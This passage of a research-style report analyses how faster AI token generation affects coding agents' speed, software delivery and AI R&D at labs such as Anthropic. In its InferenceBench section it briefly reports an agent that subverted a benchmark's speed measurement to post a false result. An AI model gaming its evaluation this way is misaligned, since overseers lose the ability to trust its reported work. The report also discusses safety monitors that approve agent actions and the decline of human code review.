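| Bai and colleagues | Search, browsing and databases | 63–84% at most | 2.7 to 6.3 times |

The 50-fold limit comes from DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions on which agents spent as little as 2% of their time running tools. It is of little use for estimating the limit for a team whose tests take ten minutes. The developers' logs come from only one research group, but they are more representative of everyday programming because they include the builds, experiments and interruptions that benchmarks leave out.

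As token generation gets faster, tools take up a larger share of the agent's response time. If the model in the developers' logs generated tokens ten times faster, tools would account for about 94% of that time, and a further tenfold increase in generation speed would make responses only about 6% faster.

### Starting tools before the model asks for them

Agents normally wait for the model to finish writing a tool call before they run the tool. *SPORK* tries to start the tool earlier. Just after the model begins its reasoning, the system makes a second request to the same model and forces it to write a tool call immediately. If the model seems confident enough in this guess, the system runs the tool while the original reasoning continues. It uses the early result only if the model eventually writes exactly the same call. Otherwise, it runs the model's final call in the usual way.

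On GAIA, when the model guessed its tool call at the start of its reasoning, it chose the right tool 98% of the time but got the whole call right only 8% of the time. By the end of the reasoning, it got the whole call right 97.5% of the time, but there was almost no time left to save. The system therefore repeats the guess as the reasoning continues and acts on the first one that passes its confidence test.

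Bai and colleagues report that this shortened the median GAIA task by 10%, from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of tasks finish, fell by 18%, from 132 to 108 seconds. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that agents answer by searching Wikipedia, the 95th percentile improved by only about 6%, because each search took less than a second. By Amdahl's law, if tools take 37% of an agent's time, hiding all of that time would make the agent at most 1.58 times as fast.

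Starting a tool call early, on a guess, saves less time when the model is faster, because the call can only overlap with the model's remaining reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes about 2,000 more tokens between the guess and the actual call. At Amazon's claimed top speed for Ergo, 2,200 tokens per second, this would take less than a second, while an average GAIA tool call takes 4.8 seconds, so at most about a fifth of the call could overlap with the reasoning. A forecaster who multiplied the gains from early starts by those from a faster model would overestimate the combined gain.

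The method also suits coding less well than web search. *SPORK* starts a tool early only if the tool just reads information, because a wrong guess with other tools could change or delete something. In coding, reading a file is usually almost instant, so starting early saves little time. The slow calls are often test runs, and an agent can't usefully test a change before the model has written it. Bai and colleagues suggest that a system able to undo its actions could start more kinds of tool early, but they haven't built one.

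### Quicker tests, parallel calls and fewer mistakes

Conventional engineering could save a good deal of time. In the bug fixes that Zheng and colleagues studied, keeping containers ready in advance could have made tasks about 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, roughly the same gain as from a model that generated tokens instantly. Tests took up the largest share of agents' command time, at 73% for Haiku and 45% for GLM. Based on all the figures together, tests used very roughly 12–15% of the time after start-up, so doubling their speed would save 6–8% of that time. Installing software packages took about another 10% of command time, most of which a team can avoid by preparing the environment beforehand.

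Agents can also run several tools at once, but they rarely do, partly because later calls often depend on earlier results. In the developers' logs, the average step included 1.2 tool calls. Bai and colleagues report that only 15–25% of calls on GAIA and SWE-bench could run alongside the previous one. If all calls took equally long and a quarter of them overlapped completely with the one before, the average response in the developers' logs would take about 15% less time. Running tests in parallel also needs memory. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a machine with 128 GB could hold only 32 to 64 agents if it reserved enough for each agent's peak use, even though its processors would be mostly idle.

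Combining several calls into one step also reduces how often the agent waits for a first token. At 3.1 seconds per step and 8.8 steps per request, those waits add up to about 27 seconds per request. Zhu and colleagues recommend combining calls and speeding up the automatic approval of commands.

A more capable model can spend less time running tools because it makes fewer mistakes. Most agents in *AgentCgroup* ran the same tests at least three times in a row at some point, and these repeats took about 7% of the time with Haiku and 21% with GLM. In a more extreme case from Yuan and colleagues, Gemma without its reasoning mode tried to edit files 2,757 times on a data-analysis benchmark, and 95% of the attempts failed. It averaged 109 turns per task, compared with 18 when reasoning was switched on. Faster token generation would have shortened each turn but would not have prevented the failed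 edits.

Wiedmann and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 5 with the largest Qwen3.5 model. On three of the four scientific tasks combined, Sonnet used about 14 tool calls per run and Qwen about 31, and Sonnet finished in 244 seconds instead of 342, though its results were slightly worse. Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the job stays the same when one part speeds up, but a more capable model may also reduce tool delays, which faster token generation can't do.

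### Long-running commands

In the developers' logs, 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they took 85% of all tool time. Halving the duration of these long calls would cut the average response time by about 25%, while eliminating every shorter call would cut it by only about 9%.

The imbalance was greatest in Claude Code, where calls longer than a minute took 92% of tool time, compared with 61% in Codex. Some of Claude Code's long calls ran a second agent, and a faster model would shorten those. Zhu and colleagues removed the command text from the published data to protect the developers' privacy, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other long calls were test suites, builds or training jobs.

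Some of these kinds of work are easier to speed up than others. A team can divide a long test suite among many machines, or first run the tests most likely to fail, but the full suite still takes at least as long as its slowest test. A training job is harder to divide, because each update to the model depends on the one before. If an agent writes a training script in two seconds instead of a minute and the job then runs for three hours, the result arrives less than 1% sooner.

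Codex already moves long commands into the background, which in principle lets it read other files or prepare the next change while it waits. But about three quarters of the Codex tool time that Zhu and colleagues could measure in detail went to a single tool, which the agent uses mostly to wait for a running command or to interrupt it. Codex was apparently spending most of that time waiting for results it needed before it could continue.

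## What faster code writing has done to software output

An agent's code still has to be reviewed, merged and released, so a team could write code several times faster and deliver only a little more software. AI companies mostly publish figures about code writing, but several researchers have also studied the later stages.

### How much code the models write

Google said in October 2024 that AI wrote about 25% of its new code, and by April 2026 it put the share at 75%. Anthropic says its models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into the shared version of its programs in May 2026. Both companies sell coding models, and the figures are their own counts.

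The share of a company's code that models write doesn't measure how much more the company produces, even if the figure is accurate. If models write 75% of the code and engineers still write as much by hand as they did before AI, the company produces four times as much code as before. But the share would also be 75% if the total amount of code hadn't changed and models had taken over three quarters of the writing. Models also tend to write longer code than people do, which raises their share without adding anything for users.

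An outside estimate suggests that AI's share of code can be much larger than the resulting gain in output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits (saved code changes) on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US. The accompanying *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) puts the resulting rise in quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, at 3.6%. The study first appeared in June 2025, so it mostly reflects tools older than today's agents.

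### The slowdown of early 2025

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is the best-known test of whether AI saves developers time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes how 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in their own projects. These projects had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

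That result is now out of date, because the time horizons of the best models grew from about an hour in early 2025 to 12 hours a year later. The trial also showed that developers can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, and that finding is less dated.

METR tried again in 2026, but Liang reports that the organization found the experiment had become unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. A trial like this needs participants who accept that they may have to do a task without it. If they hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the results will understate its benefit. Liang takes the refusals as a sign that AI has real value. They do show that developers prefer to work with AI, but the developers in the first trial also thought it was helping them.

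### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one software company over 28 months. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main program. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. The company did not limit the use of its AI tools.

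The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

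The estimated effect depends on the method. A simpler model that averages the gain over all months after adoption gives 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give 14% and 18%, and neither result is clearly distinguishable from zero. He et al. argue that these two methods understate the effect because they attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, while the gain was perhaps 50%.

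The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests for new features rose 2.1-fold per developer. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request by the end.

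The gains depended heavily on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This helps explain METR's result, since the developers in its trial worked on large, mature projects. In other trials, developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI.

### From merged code to released software

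Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software releases in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers and Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

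The table shows how much each measure rose 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The middle column covers agents that work alongside a developer, and the last adds agents that work alone.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a developer | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
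| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

With all the tools, developers changed about 17 times as many lines and published 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions for users). Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% for GitHub's own agent and 0.2% for OpenAI's Codex, neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, and the gains were larger for less active developers. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The 180% figure therefore probably overstates the growth in total commits.

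The figure for releases may instead be too low. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year even if each version contains twice as many improvements. Demirer and colleagues have little direct evidence on software quality, so the true rise in what developers delivered could be well above 30%.

Developers often adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which could inflate all the results. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two non-AI tools. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23% rise. Both are far below the 109% for agents that work alongside a developer.

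Developers released more software, but the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months stayed flat or fell. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

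Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were worse or whether people had no more time and attention to give them. The data also miss much of what professional developers do, because they don't cover software that companies write for their own use, and improvements to an existing app would not count as use of a new one.

The studies are easier to reconcile as measurements of different stages. Trials on isolated tasks mostly measure how long it takes to produce working code. The company's pull requests show how much code passed review, while GitHub releases and app downloads show how much reached users. The gain generally shrinks from each stage to the next. Timing also matters, since METR's trial studied developers using early tools, whereas the company's largest gains came after about nine months of use.

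It is less clear whether the gains grew because people got better at using AI or because the models improved. In a study by He and colleagues, the gain grew as developers used AI more, but the researchers can't separate the effect of practice from that of better models released over the same months. When they tested a made-up release date, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues find that the gains from agents grew around major model releases, and they conclude that better models mattered more than practice.

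### Why so little of the gain reaches users

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which every stage combines the output of the one before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and people put in the same effort as before, the output of the next stage rises by this factor:

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can make up for a lack of human effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ as the share of the work that gets faster and A as its speed-up. Demirer and colleagues estimate θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, using the results for autocomplete because it only helps people write code. When σ is below 0.5, speeding up the earlier stage increases the next stage's output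 by even less than Amdahl's law predicts.

If writing code became infinitely fast and everything else stayed the same, the number of files changed could rise by at most 59% with these values, compared with a fourfold increase under Amdahl's law. After four more stages, releases would rise by about 9.5%. In the same model, autocomplete, which multiplied the number of lines by 3.3, already raises releases by 9.1%, so any further increase in the speed of writing code would add less than half a percentage point.

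This ceiling is too low for a team that can reorganise, because developers who spend less time writing can spend more time reviewing. Demirer and colleagues also assume that θ and σ are the same at every stage, and they call the model highly stylised. Still, it helps to interpret the results for agents. Releases rose by 20% among people who adopted agents that worked alongside them, about twice the model's ceiling for faster writing alone. Demirer and colleagues attribute the additional gains to agents helping at later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. If they are right, those gains came from what the agents could do, and even faster writing would have added almost nothing.

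In-depth interviews with five software professionals in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) also point to specification and review as the slow stages. One of the five, a software architect, said that two thirds of the time went into refining the specification, which describes what the software should do, and that reviewing AI-written code by hand took three to four times as long as generating it. If both estimates describe the same projects and nothing else takes time, generation accounts for only 7–8% of the total. A model that generated code instantly would then make the work at most 1.09 times as fast. One architect's estimates are weak evidence, but they illustrate how little faster generation may help once code writing is already quick.

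The quality of a specification also matters more than it used to. The same architect pointed out that an experienced engineer will object to a poor specification, whereas a model will build it as written.

Code review is the best-documented bottleneck. Farrag cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which a 98% rise in merged pull requests came with a 91% rise in review time, while the companies' overall delivery measures stayed flat. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

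The position paper *When Code Becomes Abundant* (Kohl and Carro, 2026) argues that the scarce part of software engineering becomes deciding what is worth building and checking that the result does what people intended. The paper offers no data, but its argument is consistent with what happened in the app stores, where many developers apparently found it easier to publish another app than to think of one that people wanted.

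### The novelty bottleneck

Liang's "novelty bottleneck" is an attempt to say how much human work remains as agents improve. He treats a task as a series of E decisions. Some are routine, so the agent can guess what the person wants. Others are novel, and the person has to tell it. Total human effort H is then:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The share of novel decisions is ν. The other terms are the human effort per decision needed to verify the output (c_v), correct mistakes (c_c) and divide the task into pieces an agent can handle (c_d). A better agent lowers these numbers, but as long as any of them stays above zero, a task with twice as many decisions takes twice as much human effort.

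In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel. A weaker agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a stronger one needs 0.36, so the stronger agent saves about 2,400 units on a task of 5,000 decisions. But 0.30 of the 0.36 units is spent telling the agent what to do, and improving the agent's accuracy cannot remove that effort. A faster agent would not change these figures, because the formula counts only human effort, not the agent's time.

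The simulations can't confirm that effort grows in proportion to the task, since Liang built that in. He says so himself, describing the formula as essentially bookkeeping. Everything depends on five assumptions, and he explains what would happen if each one failed:

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Each decision is roughly independent and takes a fixed amount of explaining | One instruction can settle many decisions, so effort may grow more slowly than the task |
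| Each decision is either novel or routine, in constant proportions | Agents can partly guess some decisions, but effort still grows in proportion |
| Checking requires someone to inspect the output | Tests or proofs can make the human effort of checking almost independent of size |
| People know what they want from the start | They have to react to what the agent produces, which adds effort |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | Later decisions need less explanation, so effort may grow much more slowly |

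The claim about growth also matters less in practice than it may seem. Liang calculates how often a person must check a long task to keep the chance of success between checks above 80%. If each of the agent's steps succeeds 95% of the time, the person must check every 4 steps. At 99%, the person must check every 22 steps, and at 99.9%, every 223. The number of checks is proportional to the length of the task in all three cases, but the 99.9% agent needs about one check for every 55 that the 95% agent needs. If agents improved that much while projects became ten times longer, people would still do far less checking than before.

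Liang also extends the model to teams, where everyone has to keep up with what the others produce. More productive agents make this harder because there is more to integrate. In his example, which uses invented values, making agents ten times as productive reduces the best team size from 100 people to 18. The project then takes 55% as long as it did without AI and uses about a tenth of the total working time, so the company saves a lot of money, but its customers' wait falls by much less.

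### Automatic checks, general rules and learning

Automatic checks are the exception with the most evidence. The one engineer who supervised the port of Bun can't have made decisions in proportion to its half a million lines of code. The old program and its tests had left little to decide or inspect. In Liang's model, human effort can stay constant when the goal is fully specified and a machine can check the result, but he argues that such tasks are rarer than people assume.

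Liang argues that checks don't reduce the share of novel decisions, because knowing whether an answer is right doesn't tell an agent what the right answer is. But elsewhere in the paper he assumes that good checks can remove up to 80% of the effort on novel decisions, since an agent can keep trying until it passes. By that formula, if 30% of decisions are novel, full automatic checking cuts human effort per decision from 0.37 to 0.08. The second version seems more realistic for code with good tests, though for new software somebody must first write them. It also makes a faster model more useful, because the model can make more attempts before anyone has to step in.

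General rules challenge the claim more directly. A team that decides once how its programs should handle errors doesn't have to decide again for every function. One engineer in Stolze and Strässle's study said that any rule that mattered had to go into automatic checks of the code. Such a rule takes the same effort to write for a thousand lines as for a million. Liang concedes that effort might grow more slowly than the task when one instruction settles many decisions, and he says his prediction that no such middle ground exists is the one "most likely to be wrong". If effort grew with the 0.8 power of task size, for example, a project ten times as large would need about 6.3 times the effort.

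It is unclear how much rules can accomplish. Stolze and Strässle also report a survey of 50 software professionals, 13 of whom used files that give an agent standing instructions. Two of the engineers they interviewed said that teams can't write down every convention and assumption in advance, and one added that automatic checks often can't show whether a design will be easy to maintain.

Learning during the task could make the largest difference. If the chance that a decision needs explaining were inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, a person would have to explain only about 5 of the first 100 decisions and 10 of the first 10,000. If the chance stayed at 10%, they would have to explain 10 and 1,000. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for his model to fail, but says that no current system learns like this. Agents add new information to their context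 during a task without changing their weights.

Agents can also keep notes. If a developer's correction goes into a file that the agent reads in every later session, nobody should have to repeat it. This is a limited form of learning, and it may explain part of the growing gains at the company He and colleagues studied, but their data can't separate it from the developers' own learning.

### Whether fast models make checking cheaper too

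In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Fast Models Need Slow Developers* (2026), Sarah Chieng of the chipmaker Cerebras argues that models that can write code quickly can also review it quickly. She says that validation becomes "basically free" when a model generates 1,200 tokens per second, compared with 40 to 60 for popular models. Developers can then run tests, have a model review each change and clean up the code after every small step, instead of at the end.

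Cerebras sells the hardware that makes such speeds possible, and Chieng gives no measurements of code quality or time saved. AI Engineer adds that tests, automated browser checks and human review still take time. If a model's review takes 5,000 tokens of output, generating it takes 100 seconds at 50 tokens per second and about four seconds at 1,200. A developer who opens 44 pull requests a month, as at the company He and colleagues studied, would wait about 70 minutes less each month with the faster model. The saving would be much larger if the model reviewed every intermediate step, as Chieng recommends.

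Chieng advises developers to guide two or three agents closely instead of leaving ten to work alone, and to limit the size of each change. She warns that without better habits, a model twenty times as fast will produce bad code twenty times as fast. Her advice seems sensible, but it limits the pace of work to how quickly a developer can understand each change.

Automated review has already spread quickly, even without especially fast models. He and colleagues report these changes in the share of pull requests that received each kind of review:

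| Kind of review | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

Because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, people still reviewed more of them than before. Careful review, meaning a written human comment, rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Automation or quick approval covered most of the rest, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

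Review still slowed AI-authored pull requests, which took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically, which reduced the delay for many of them.

Open-source projects often merge AI-written changes faster than human-written ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found this to be true, on average, for all five agents it examined, and suggests that the agents' changes may be smaller and more focused. *On Autopilot?* (2026) offers a less reassuring explanation: most of the pull requests it studied that people had written with AI closed without explicit review. Projects also merged those from contributors with little stake in the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

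The amount of human review also seems to depend on how heavily developers rely on agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to 40% in projects that stayed active throughout, and to below 30% overall.

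The study by He and colleagues doesn't show whether automated review catches enough mistakes to replace the human review that is disappearing, because they measured how many pull requests it covered, not how accurate it was. They found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose by two thirds, from 9% to 15%.

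The company's bug fixes per developer also rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, but this figure is harder to interpret. Developers may finally have had time to fix old faults, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no record of when each fault first appeared. They also couldn't measure failures in use or how hard the code will be to maintain. One engineer told Stolze and Strässle that AI-written code could work correctly without anyone understanding why. That problem would not show up in any of these figures until someone had to change the code.

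How much review a team can safely leave to models depends on what the software does. The architect in the same study said that people may not need to understand a short-lived prototype's code line by line, but that they must understand every statement in a database migration. Faster models could greatly shorten work on prototypes, but someone still has to read the code for a migration.

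## How faster coding feeds back into AI research

AI laboratories face the same delays in testing and review as other software companies, but some of the code they write makes the next agents better or faster. Their agents work on training code, run experiments on new training methods and improve the software that serves finished models. If the agents finish this work sooner, the next model arrives sooner, and if that model is more capable or faster, it in turn speeds up work on its successor.

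Faster generation helps much more at some steps of this loop than at others:

| Step | What faster generation shortens | What takes as long as before |
|---|---|---|
| Writing research code | Drafting and each round of debugging | Test runs, and people's decisions about what to try |
| Running experiments | Setting up each run and reading the results | The run itself and the queue for chips |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's attempts at practice tasks | The tests those attempts run, and updates to the weights |
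| Training on existing text | Almost nothing | The whole run |
| Improving serving software | Writing and revising each version | Measuring each version's speed |

### Why reinforcement learning waits for the slowest attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The next round uses the new weights. The model has to write out every attempt, so generating tokens is part of training.

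Suppose a training round consists of 1,000 parallel coding attempts, each generating 100 tokens per second. Most need 20,000 tokens and finish in a little over three minutes, but the longest needs 200,000 and takes 33 minutes. Updating the weights takes two more minutes, so the round lasts about 35 minutes, and the chips are underused for most of that time. Running more copies of the model wouldn't shorten the round, because the longest attempt has to generate its tokens one after another. A model that generates tokens ten times faster would cut the round to just over five minutes, so the laboratory could run six to seven times as many rounds a day.

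The gain is smaller if the attempts also run slow tests. If the longest attempt spends 20 minutes waiting for tests, the same increase in speed makes the round only 2.2 times as fast.

Developers have other ways to reduce the waiting. They can cut off the longest attempts, but these may be on the hard tasks that the model most needs training on. They can also start new attempts before the old ones finish, but some attempts then come from an older version of the model than the one being trained, which can make training less stable.

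The fastest chips are of little use for reinforcement learning, because it changes the model's weights after every round and a hardwired chip such as Taalas's HC1 has them built in. The small modifications that the HC1 allows might be enough for limited training, but a laboratory would normally need programmable hardware, such as the SRAM systems from Cerebras and Groq. Speculative decoding has a milder version of this problem, because the draft model's guesses get worse as the main model changes.

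### Large training runs and scarce chips

Before reinforcement learning, a model learns from a huge amount of existing text. The hardware can process a whole passage in parallel, much as it does in prefill, so the model's writing speed doesn't affect how long this training takes. If a team spends one month preparing the code and three months on the training run, agents that did the preparation ten times faster would cut the total only from 4 months to 3.1.

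Agents can save more time when something breaks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. Anthropic says such work would normally take two to three days.

Laboratories usually test ideas on smaller models first, and the number of chips limits how many ideas they can test. Suppose researchers can prepare 60 experiments a week and the chips can run 100. If agents prepared 600, the chips could still run only 100, so a tenfold increase in preparation would raise the number of experiments run by two thirds. After that, the laboratory gains only by choosing better experiments or making each one use less computing, and both depend more on an agent's capability than on its speed. Similarly, Anthropic reports that its employees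 now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Running them faster would take more hardware for the same number of tokens, so Anthropic would have fewer chips left to test what the agents propose.

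Anthropic's monitoring data suggest that those agents may spend most of their time waiting for commands and experiments. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about one every 80 seconds for each of 30,000 agents working around the clock. In the developers' logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, an average Codex step took about 10 seconds of the model's time. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's agents may write more at each step, and the billion decisions may not come from exactly the same 30,000 agents.

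An automatic monitor also has to approve every action before the agent can carry it out. This check usually takes seconds, which matters little today. But a model generating 2,200 tokens per second would write an average Codex step in about a fifth of a second, so the safety check would take longer than the writing.

### What agents contribute to research

Anthropic gives each new model the same optimisation test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

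Anthropic warns that these are not real-world training speed-ups, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. A laboratory has presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from its main training code. The test still shows rapid improvement at work that suits fast agents well, since the goal is fixed and a program can measure every attempt.

Agents have also studied a more open-ended question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, which may explain some of their lead. The agents'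 method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

Agents are weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments at which a colleague had taken an unhelpful detour, and had several models suggest a next step for each. Another model, given the outcome of each session, rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 better than the human's choice 51% of the time and the one from Mythos Preview better 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A fast agent with poor judgment would fill the queue for chips with experiments not worth running.

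Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure the overall share of the company's AI research and development done by agents. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

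Anthropic bases the index on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% of work that Claude leads had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. The real gain would be smaller because people still have to supervise Claude.

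OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". But in October its agents still failed at most of its researchers' longer tasks when working alone, and Naam thinks their recent progress on such tasks has been slow. These measures of research work all come from the companies, and none shows how much sooner a new model arrived because of AI help.

### Agents that optimise serving software

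*InferenceBench* (2026), an independent benchmark, tests whether agents can make models faster. Each of 15 combinations of model and agent program had two hours and one Nvidia H100 chip to speed up a small language model. The researchers measured the wait for the first token, generation speed, throughput with many users, and a mixture of all three. The table shows some results as multiples of the speed of an unoptimised program.

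| Method | Generation speed for one user | Throughput | All four tests combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, a widely used serving program, on default settings | 2.3 | 48.7 | 4.1 |
| Best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 | 8.1 |
| Conventional automatic search over vLLM's settings | 15.2 | 46.7 | 11.5 |

The best agent generated text about five times as fast as vLLM on its default settings. But a conventional search, which tries combinations of settings and learns from their scores, did better in the same two hours. Every agent did worse on throughput, on average, than the default settings.

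The agents knew what to try but tested few options. Quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits) came up in 96% of runs, but the median run launched only one set of non-default settings. Some agents also found a good configuration and then lost it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a combined score of 3.9, and would have scored 7.8 if the researchers had counted the best working server from each run. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 2.3 to 8.6 when its instructions told it to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time and keep the last 15 minutes for validation.

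Extra time did not help much, which suggests that faster generation wouldn't have either. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.4 with two hours and 3.2 with eight, partly because longer runs more often ended with a broken or disqualified server. One disqualified server, built by an agent using GPT-5.3 Codex, was recorded at 118 million tokens per second because the agent had subverted the measurement.

These agents used older models and had no engineer guiding them, so a laboratory could probably get better results from its own agents. But once engineers have compressed the weights and added speculative decoding, further large gains in speed have to come mainly from new hardware or a different model.

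### Has progress at Anthropic accelerated?

The strongest evidence that the whole loop is having an effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that AI development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3.

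The main measurement is METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

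METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's added contribution, so AI would be multiplying the rate of progress by about 1.7. This excludes whatever help researchers already got from AI before October 2025.

Models can improve faster for reasons other than faster coding. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models. Writing before METR's assessment, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted that a feedback loop explained that spring's jump in Anthropic's results. He suggested that the company might have been catching up with competitors or using unusually large amounts of computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much as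 earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

METR's later findings count against Todd's second explanation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI's role is harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

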